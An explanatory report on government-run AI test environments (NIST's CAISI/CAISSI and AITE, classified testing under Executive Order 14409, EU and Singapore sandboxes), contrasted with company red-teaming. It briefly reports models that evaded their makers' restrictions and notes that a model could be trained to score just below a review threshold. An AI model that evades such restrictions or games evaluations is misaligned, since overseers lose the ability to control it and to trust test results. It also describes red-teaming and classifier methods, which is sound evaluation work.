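# Government-run test environments for AI systems: purposes, design choices and comparison with company-run red-teaming

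## What a government test environment is

A government test environment for AI is a setting in which the state, rather than the company that built a model, decides how to test it. In a typical American case, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives government testers access to a new model before its public release, often with the model's refusals weakened or removed. The testers choose the tasks, in areas such as hacking or biology, and the developer need not have seen them. CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, does this testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

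The "environment" is all the computers, data, tasks, rules and staff used to test an AI system under controlled conditions. "Testbed" means the same thing, although journalists sometimes use it for an institution. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), for example, uses "AI testbed" to mean the entire US institute.

An evaluation is a structured test with defined tasks and a way of scoring them. Red-teaming is a looser, open-ended kind of evaluation in which testers attack or provoke a system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses before others do. The term began in American war games, where "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and it came to AI through cybersecurity. According to a 2025 write-up of an AI testing workshop by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testers are usually told what the model is not supposed to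 do, then prompt it repeatedly using different strategies. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves very little, since a better attacker might have succeeded. CSET complains that people still hear "we will red-team this model" as a promise of safety.

Officials don't all use "red-teaming" the same way. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define it as third-party safety and security testing. That definition is narrower than actual practice, because developers routinely red-team their own models.

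Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, using better prompts, tools or extra training. A model that refuses to write attack code will score zero on a hacking test, however skilled it is. So testers who want to measure skill ask for a copy with the safeguards off, while those checking whether the safeguards hold need them on. CSET found that people use "red-teaming" for both jobs, and suggested that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include a copy without them for comparison.

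Finally, sequestered data is test material that the tester keeps from developers so that no model can have trained on it. A model that has trained on the questions may reproduce memorized answers.

### The parts

Every test environment has the same six parts, and most disputes over who should do the testing concern one of them. A hacking test illustrates the six parts well.

A test environment includes the model, which testers may get in different forms. They may use the ordinary product over the internet with its filters in place, a special version without safeguards, or the trained parameters themselves. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so testers don't need to ask the developer for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models in NIST's list of completed assessments, are both open-weight. What surrounds the model also matters. CSET notes that most red-teaming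 exercises test a single model in isolation, but the damage an attacker could do with it depends on the attacker's expertise and the network under attack.

A test environment also includes tasks for the model to attempt. In a hacking test, the model might have to exploit several weaknesses in a practice network to fetch a hidden file. If those weaknesses look nothing like the ones in real networks, the score won't mean much, however carefully the testers compute it.

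The test computers have to be isolated so that a model trying to break into systems cannot reach a real hospital or bank, and so that models cannot look up a solution online instead of working it out. In classified testing, the machines must also prevent government secrets from leaking.

Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the model got the file. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that NIST released for comment in early 2026, covers this kind of automated test. Scoring is harder when the model has written, for instance, a laboratory protocol, and only a biologist can judge whether it would work. Testers also need to repeat each test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of runs, ten runs have about an 82% chance of missing it (0.98 to the tenth power), and testers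 need roughly 150 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

The fifth part is staff. Some of them must know what a real attack or weapon looks like, and few people with that knowledge work on AI. The US government set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring together such experts from several agencies. CISA, a founding member, contributes people whose job is to break into computer systems.

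Finally, a government test environment has rules on who sees the results, who may publish them, and who must act on them. Early US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Developer, outside assessor, state

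The developer knows the model best. Its staff can test the model during training, with full access, and quickly fix the problems they find. But they have a conflict of interest because their employer wants to sell the model.

Outside assessors, such as METR and Apollo Research, are part of neither the developer nor the government. They have no product to ship, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites them, and the developer can attach terms to the invitation.

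The state has advantages that neither of the others can match. Its testers can draw on classified knowledge of what hostile governments and criminals are trying to do, and they work close to officials who can order a power company to patch its systems. But the US government mostly lacks a right to access developers' models. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines to take part.

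ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. Nobody does this for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time. An open-weight model is the closest equivalent to a car bought from a dealer, because testers can download it.

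The testers also tend to look for different things. CSET observes that developers building commercial products may care mainly about product safety, from false answers to banned content, while national-security bodies look for society-wide harm, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two competent red teams can therefore examine the same model and produce reports that hardly overlap.

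The distinction between government and company testing is not always clear in practice, because a government may hire an assessor and a developer may bring in outsiders for its own red team. A test environment is government-run if a government chose the tasks, controlled the machines and decides what happens to the findings, even if someone else entered the prompts.

### Four things that governments run

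Governments use the same few words for arrangements that have little in common.

Open measurement facilities are the most public type of government test environment. The tester announces what it will measure, developers submit systems, and every system is tested on the same data. In July 2026, NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a facility of this type that grades models on data only NIST supplies (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

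In a classified assessment, both the tasks and the answers may contain secrets. Under Executive Order 14409, US security agencies are to use a classified process to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Other national security testing is unclassified, including the evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks that the centre at NIST is responsible for leading. The centre's agreements with developers also allow for work in classified settings.

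In a sector testbed, people try an AI product in the place where it will be used, such as a hospital ward, farm or factory floor, or in a copy of that place. The European Union part-funds facilities for all three settings. The testers want to know whether the product does its job there without hurting anyone. That question is older than AI. Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The machine failed when operations ran in the wrong order. Such faults are hard to reproduce, so testing the code by itself could easily miss one.

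A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tries out a product while the regulator relaxes or clarifies some rules for the duration. This differs from a sandbox in computing, which is an isolated machine where a program can do no damage. A regulatory sandbox may include no technical test, and a firm may come out with only a clear statement of how the law applies to it. A government that counts its sandboxes as testing capacity may therefore overstate how much testing it can do. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have access to a regulatory sandbox for AI.

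### What state testing is for

Officials most often say the purpose is to warn the government of dangerous capabilities before a model is widely available, such as the ability to find vulnerabilities in the software that runs a water system. Executive Order 14409 therefore sets up a voluntary review that gives agencies up to 30 days with a new system before its developer releases it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

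Another purpose is to compare systems. NIST's centre assesses American and foreign systems, and looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. Competition is part of the reason. A March presentation (NIST 2026) lists tracking the contest with China among the centre's focus areas, alongside supporting AI adoption across the US economy. It is a little awkward for one small office to both promote AI and look for its flaws.

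State testers can also check developers' claims. Companies publish little about how they test, for reasons CSET calls understandable (protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers), so outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word. A second test by someone with no stake in the sale is the obvious remedy, provided the tester gets enough access.

Helping small firms and advising buyers are two more modest purposes. A start-up can't afford a secure laboratory or a legal department, which is roughly why the EU's AI Act gives small firms free access to sandboxes. For buyers, NIST's centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

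The remaining purpose is measurement science, or working out how to test AI. The other purposes all depend on tests that measure what they are supposed to, and CSET's workshop participants agreed that red-teaming had no best practices. NIST works on this with an international network of government institutes. NIST (2026) reported that the network's members met in December 2025 to discuss good practice and open questions in automated evaluation.

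No single test can serve all of these purposes. A buyer needs to know how the product behaves as sold, with safeguards on, while an agency worried about attackers wants it tested with them off. Buyers can use results to compare products only if the results are published, but a warning about an unfixed weakness may have to be kept confidential.

### The institutions

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at a summit Britain hosted that month. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. MeriTalk's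 *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the news to June 3. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably changed within two weeks of the order. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) noted on October 2 that NIST was still updating its vocabulary, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12.

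As of December 2026, CAISSI is the US government's main point of contact for developers who want or agree to have a model tested. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and that it has stopped publishing its research, though NIST still posts guidance under its name. It has no permanent director. One director served for a few days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

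CAISSI is formally part of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department, but it is less clear who it answers to in practice. Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

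NIST runs AITE. The National Security Agency leads the separate classified process under Executive Order 14409, with CISA, the Defense Department and the same two White House officials. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no more power than CAISSI to compel a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI and CAISSI run some tests together.

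## The case for open public test facilities

People who favour open test facilities want a neutral public body to host tests that anyone may enter, use data that no model has trained on, and publish the scores. NIST (2026) describes AITE in nearly those terms. The agency wants to be a "neutral 3rd party", use data that its owners would rather not release, and measure how good the best models are across many fields.

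At present, the public learns how well an AI model performs from its developer, which releases the model together with a table of its scores on public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can download. The developer chooses the benchmarks, writes the prompts and runs the tests. A rival may do all of this differently, so a buyer who sees 71% for one model and 68% for the other can't tell which is better. The questions are also on the internet, where developers get much of their training data, so even a developer that isn't trying to cheat may train its model on them and report a misleading score.

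An open facility tests every model on the same hidden questions. A university group can enter on the same terms as Google, without a security clearance or a contact in government. People with useful private data also benefit, since a laboratory with years of unpublished images can find out which model reads them best without giving the images away.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy in some subject is 60%. It takes a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of which were in its training data along with the answers, and gets all 200 right. It also gets 60% of the other 800 right, which is 480. Its total is 680, and the developer reports 68%.

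In general, if a share f of the questions has leaked and the true accuracy is a, the score is f + (1 − f) × a. The leak therefore adds f × (1 − a), so weak models gain more from it than strong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only two points from the same 200 questions. A leak can also reverse a ranking. A model with a true accuracy of 65% that had not seen the leaked questions would rank below the model that scored 68%, despite being more accurate.

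Error bars don't correct for this problem. With 1,000 questions, the usual 95% interval around a score of 68% runs from about 65% to 71%, well above the true figure of 60%. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the testers picked, and it rests on the basic assumption that the model hasn't already seen the answers. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on benchmark statistics, warns that common ways of reporting results may rest on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

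Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete them. But a search for exact matches will miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders have to trust that the developer searched properly. Keeping the questions secret is simpler, but testing a model on its developer's own servers gives the developer a copy of every question.

### How AITE works

Data providers are one of AITE's two kinds of participants. Each brings an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, NIST measures leading models on that task, and the provider doesn't have to build its own testing operation. NIST can't take everyone in the early phases, so it will choose data providers by how easily it can add their test and how much difference it expects the test to make.

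According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a provider can submit any model that works with the facility's software interface and meets the evaluation rules. The provider signs a participation agreement and joins a queue, which NIST works through first come, first served, as capacity allows. NIST then runs the model on the sequestered data and compares its answers with reference answers. The provider learns how its model and others did on the same material.

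Both sides hand over something valuable, and NIST promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that isn't secret but that agencies must restrict. NIST may not yet have the security to keep this promise, because its road map still lists security good enough for operational data of this kind among its aims for the finished facility.

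NIST then publishes the result on a public leaderboard, which is to show each model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that the agency posts results for all submitted systems and identifies the organisations that submitted them, with summary reports at least once a year. Firms therefore cannot enter privately and release only the scores they like, which would skew the leaderboard towards good results.

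AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases. In the first, NIST will accept a very limited number of additional tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders. It will accept a small number in the second, while it widens the range of tasks, and a large number in the third. The fourth phase is continuous growth. NIST ultimately wants hundreds of tests that run automatically, but it has set no dates and says the timing depends on capacity and on how many people take part.

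### The first three tests

In each of the first three tests, the model looks at images and gives a short answer that a program can score.

One test concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap individual electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. Physicists currently tune them by trial and error, which won't work for devices with many dots. The model receives 641 images, each a patch of a diagram showing how a device's electrical response changes with voltage. For each image, it must give the probabilities that the patch shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. According to the test specification (NIST, 2026), an algorithm based on well-established physics produced the reference answers, and four experts independently checked them.

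The score is the mean squared error. For each image, NIST takes the difference between the model's probability and the reference probability for each of the three states, squares the differences and averages them. Suppose an image certainly shows a double dot, and the model assigns 70% to double, 20% to single and 10% to none. The differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.14, and the error is about 0.05. A model that assigned 100% to a wrong state would score 0.67.

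The genome test has 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data. Each image comes with a list of supposed variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome, and the model must decide whether the whole list is right. Variants are rare, so NIST (2026) picked images from difficult regions of the genome. The error score averages how often the model accepts a faulty list and how often it rejects a correct one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

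The public safety test gives the model 3,000 sets of three frames, each set taken in order from one video, and the model classifies each set as showing evidence of a public safety event or not. The videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assumes that a real event occurs 1% of the time. It scales the scores so that a system that never raises an alarm gets 1, and lower scores are better. The score is therefore the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate.

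In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from the fall of 2025. Most of its scores were very poor. On the genome test, its average error rate was 0.56 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.57), which is reliably worse than flipping a coin. On the quantum dot test, its error was 0.27 (interval 0.24 to 0.30). A program that ignored the picture and always answered "one third, one third, one third" could never score worse than 0.22.

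The model scored an apparently excellent 0.07 on the public safety test. With NIST's weights, a single false alarm in 3,000 sets would have added at least 0.66 to the score, so if NIST applied the formula as printed, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. The weights are strange because they treat a missed event as a twentieth as bad as a false alarm. Few fire chiefs would consider missing a fire less serious than making a dispatcher check some pictures unnecessarily. NIST may have a good explanation, or the two weights may be reversed.

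Results from one old example model don't show what current frontier models can do on these tasks. They do support the case for openness, because anyone can read the specification, work out what a score means and object to the scoring weights, which outsiders can't do with a company's private tests.

### What face recognition testing changed

NIST has already run this kind of programme for face recognition. It has tested commercial software since 2000 and has accepted submissions on a rolling basis since 2017. Vendors submit their software in compiled form, so NIST can run it but can't read its source code. NIST tests it on its own computers, using images the vendor never sees, such as visa photographs and police mugshots, and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name. It limits how often a vendor can submit, which makes it harder to learn about the hidden images by trial and error.

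The tests produced a trustworthy public record of progress. In 2018 NIST reported that the best face recognition software failed to find a person who was in the database in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. This figure was much harder for buyers to dismiss than a vendor's claim about its own product, because vendors have an incentive to exaggerate. Vendors now advertise their NIST rankings.

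The programme also produced findings that vendors did not want to publicise. In December 2019 three NIST researchers, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million images of more than 8 million people. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The gap varied greatly between products, and a police department could look up how a particular one performed. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. These results made it difficult to argue that the problem was imaginary or that it was an unavoidable feature of the technology.

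A standing facility can also answer new questions quickly. When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST drew digital masks onto photographs it already held and reran 89 algorithms on them. Even the best algorithms failed to match between 5% and 50% of masked faces to unmasked photographs of the same person. NIST published the results in July, a few months into the pandemic, and later that year it tested new software that developers had adapted to masks.

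The precedent is good, but face recognition is unusually easy to test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Users might ask a general-purpose model for a legal brief or a week of programming, and those tasks have no hidden set of right answers to score against.

### Huang's proposal for a federal testbed

The idea of doing something similar for AI in general predates AITE. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Tina Huang (2022) proposed that NIST test the AI systems that federal agencies buy and use to serve the public. The memo came out in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and it reflects the concerns of that time. One of its examples is an Amazon hiring algorithm that had learned from a decade of the company's records to mark down applications containing the word "women". Another is a set of medical devices that detected collapsed lungs accurately at one hospital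 but less accurately at another with different patients.

The second example is a strong argument for outside testing even when a developer is honest, because one who had tested only at the first hospital would believe that the device worked.

Under Huang's plan, an agency would submit each model with an information packet covering its purpose and makers, its training data and how they obtained it, and the groups of people the model would affect. A team at NIST would then decide how to test each one. The team would include lawyers, economists and anthropologists as well as engineers. It would write a "report card" giving its methods and results, the ways the model could malfunction, and how the agency should monitor it once in use.

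Huang explicitly rejects a uniform set of tests or metrics, because a benefits calculator and a park guide can fail in completely different ways. AITE instead gives every model the same data and the same metric. An agency would learn much more about a single system from Huang's approach, but no one could use it to rank systems, and each report card would take a team of specialists some time to write. AITE's tests take little effort to repeat and allow comparison, but they can include only questions with a right answer. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on which the agency took comments until October, starts from the same problem as Huang's approach, that requirements and methods vary from one application to another.

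### Facilities that serve firms

Other public facilities are open in the sense that firms can bring a product to them and get help, but the results mostly go to the firm.

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched an open test facility for the power industry, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, in April 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electric utilities, grid operators, vendors and researchers can upload a model used in energy planning or grid management and attack it. They learn how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose private data under attack, and how it performs when something else has failed. They can also put two models through the same attacks to see which is more robust and by how much, which would help a utility choose between two forecasting products.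 The launch notice mentions no public leaderboard.

Three months later the same laboratory released Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and to agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual practice of benchmarking language models by giving them all the same fixed set of challenges. This changes only the model, although the result also depends on the instructions, the tools and the system in which the model works. With Stormbreaker, a user can keep the model fixed and vary one of those instead, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The criticism also applies to AITE, because its leaderboard shows which model did best with NIST's prompt but not how the models would do with a different one.

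Europe has four networks of sector testbeds, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which cover hospitals, farms, factories and cities. The European Commission and national governments set them up in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Firms bring products that are nearly ready to sell. The maker of a weeding robot, for instance, can try it in a working field and get measurements and advice to help improve the machine or persuade a customer. Smaller firms can get a reduced price.

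Article 57 of the AI Act sets out how the EU's regulatory sandboxes work. A firm brings an unfinished system and agrees a plan with a national authority for developing and testing it. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the firm receives an exit report, which it can show to the bodies that check whether its product complies with the Act. Those bodies must take the report into account favourably. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. The exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree.

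Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026, alone or jointly with others, but many were going to miss that deadline. An amendment to the Act, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27. The law firm CMS gives the new deadline as August 2, 2027, and notes that the EU's AI Office may now set up a sandbox too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the purpose of the new sandboxes as supporting innovation.

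Singapore has a third arrangement, in which the government helps firms find specialist testers but neither chooses the tasks nor runs the machines. Its media and technology regulator and a foundation the regulator set up ran a pilot in early 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. They turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox that July. Firms bring applications that real people use, such as customer service chatbots, rather than bare models. Specialists test the applications, and the government gets practical lessons to share with others. In the pilot, firms rarely had suitable test data and usually had to create it. Testers also often had to examine the steps inside an application because they couldn't learn enough from its final answers.

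All of these help small firms much more than they help a member of the public who wants to know whether a product is any good. Of the facilities described here, only AITE and the face recognition programme routinely publish scores under the submitter's name. The others have a sensible reason for privacy, since firms might stop coming if every failure became public.

### Objections

One objection is that entry is voluntary. A developer who expects an embarrassing score can stay away, which leaves the leaderboard with only the developers who expected to do well. For example, NIST's 2019 findings on race and face recognition did not include Amazon's Rekognition, which the company was marketing to police forces at the time. Amazon said that Rekognition ran in the cloud and didn't fit NIST's method of testing.

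Every leading AI developer could make the same excuse, if it was one. A face recognition vendor could send NIST a small file that ran on ordinary computers, but a frontier model's parameters need a great deal of specialised hardware to run and are among its developer's most valuable assets. It is hard to imagine OpenAI or Anthropic handing them to a facility that offers only the protection due to unclassified information. NIST could instead send its questions to the developer's servers, but it would then have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them, which a sequestered test is meant to avoid.

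Supporters have two reasonable replies. First, NIST can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, including many that small firms and public agencies use. Second, customers can give developers a reason to take part. Face recognition vendors kept submitting software for two decades without any general legal duty to do so, because a good NIST result helped them sell it. The federal government could refuse to buy AI that had no score. Whether this would persuade the largest developers depends on how much they want government contracts and whether they think AITE's tasks are relevant to their products.

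Another objection is that the available tests are currently very narrow. NIST's AITE opened with three image tests, in physics, genetics and video monitoring. None of them involves writing software, giving medical advice or acting as an agent over several hours, and none tests for dangerous abilities. In its guidance on AITE, NIST tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. With many more datasets, NIST thinks, "some generalization of results might be possible in some circumstances".

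This caution is correct, and it limits how far AITE supports the argument. The strongest claim for open facilities is that they would give buyers and voters a reliable picture of AI performance, but three narrow tests can do that only for the tasks they cover. Hundreds of tests would be much better, particularly if the data came from people who needed the task done, which is the purpose of the data-provider track. However, adding tests is slow, because somebody has to own suitable private data, agree on the right answers and get experts to check them. The queue also gives no priority to the models that matter most, so a system that millions of people use every day would wait behind a student project that arrived an hour earlier.

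NIST also states that its reports are not approvals or recommendations of any product, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe to use will not find out from the leaderboard. This policy is reasonable for a measurement agency. If NIST certified products, it would share the blame when one failed, and vendors would lobby it over the pass mark. But a company that ranks first will advertise the ranking without the disclaimer, as face recognition vendors do.

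Adding more tests and entrants can't resolve the objection that results on some tasks are dangerous to publish. Publishing scores for reading quantum dot diagrams harms no one, but publishing named models' scores for breaking into power stations would show attackers which model to use.

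## The case for classified testing by security agencies

Supporters of classified testing argue that an open facility can't run some tests. To check whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know how people build them, or at least which steps are hard and which plausible answers are wrong. To check whether a model can break into a power station, it helps to know where real power stations are weak. Security agencies have much of this knowledge and keep it secret for good reasons. Supporters therefore want those agencies to write the tests, run them on secure machines and share the results only with people who need them.

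Some test tasks contain dangerous information. A realistic hacking task may rely on a flaw that operators haven't yet fixed, so publishing the task would reveal the flaw. A good biology question may point to the step at which most amateurs fail. Publishing scores can help attackers choose a model. Publishing the exact score that triggers a review is also risky, because a developer could train a model to score just below it.

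Security agencies also know what attackers are currently failing to do. If a hostile group can get into a water company's office network but can't reach the machines that run the pumps, a useful test would check whether a model could help the group reach them. A company can hire former officials to help write such a test, but they aren't allowed to share the classified information they learned in government.

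### Testing Claude on nuclear weapons

The case for classified testing is clearest for nuclear weapons. Under US law, information about their design counts as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a government file. A developer writing its own test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge would have to ask vague questions or create an answer key that it might not be legally allowed to keep.

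Anthropic took this problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, probably the first time anyone had put a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

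The agency's staff red-teamed Claude models for a year. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. When Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* in August 2025, the company was already running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic.

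The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of them. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

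The absence of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that the classifier would raise few in real use. If its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of the whole set, then about 73% of the prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier could get all 80 right and still have an actual false alarm rate of nearly 4%. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless, so even a low rate would produce mostly false flags. If 10 in 10,000 conversations were dangerous, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false flags alongside nine or ten real ones.

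Anthropic found false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

The best evidence here for classified testing is that the NNSA gave a private company something it could use without revealing its secrets. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that papers on AI and nuclear threats may spread dangerous information, and the Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it. The public learned how well the classifier worked on invented prompts, but Anthropic's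 account left out how much help Claude had given the NNSA's testers, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

### Why the policy came in 2026

The Trump administration initially opposed most oversight of AI. It rescinded Biden's main AI order on its first day in office, and its action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race with China that American companies would win if the government left them alone.

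In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in existing software. A system's owner can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Anthropic and the administration initially tried to restrict access. But according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, experts soon concluded that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long. Restricting one model could therefore only delay access to such abilities, and the government needed to know which other models had them, preferably before criminals found out. Klare also attributes the change of policy to models that had evaded their makers' restrictions, and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military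 uses of Claude.

Because of this history, the classified test the administration ordered covers only hacking. Agencies test for nuclear and biological weapons, where the argument that testers need secret knowledge is strongest, under separate agreements with developers. The argument is weaker for hacking, since many of the best hackers work for private companies and no agency had to tell Anthropic what Mythos could do. Supporters can reply that Anthropic doesn't know which flaws foreign intelligence services are already exploiting, or how the government's secret networks are built.

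Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win" for the industry and thought the order was otherwise much the same as the earlier drafts.

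### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing.

It required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the Director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Director of CISA) to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). So NIST, whose centre already tests frontier models, has only a supporting role.

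The departments must also maintain the benchmark. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes this to mean that the benchmark will change as models improve. It would have to change, because a dozen ordinary models might soon pass a threshold that only the best model could pass in June 2026.

The same three departments determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA then makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. The phrase could refer to the threshold, to the decision on a particular model or to both, though Cooley reads it as the decision on a particular model. On either reading, the NSA helps to write the test and decides which models meet it.

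Participation under the order is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later than those partners, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer that offered only a week would still comply with the order. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

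The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't name any, but elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. The scheme would protect people through this early access. A test can show that a model is good at breaking into water systems, but the systems stay vulnerable until somebody uses that knowledge to fix them. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that early access could also have commercial value. A bank that got the best model weeks before its rivals might well use it for other business besides security.

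Finally, the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the matters Congress might want to examine, since it is unclear what resources the agencies will have to build a benchmark.

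### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and briefed companies on August 4. It has not published the document, so the public knows only what people familiar with it have told reporters.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. The definition leaves out open models. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs are kept of everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. At a briefing, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

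Testers have good reason to prefer nearly finished models, because further training can change what a model can do, and a test of an early version may soon be out of date. The drawback is that the developer learns of any problems shortly before launch and has little time to respond.

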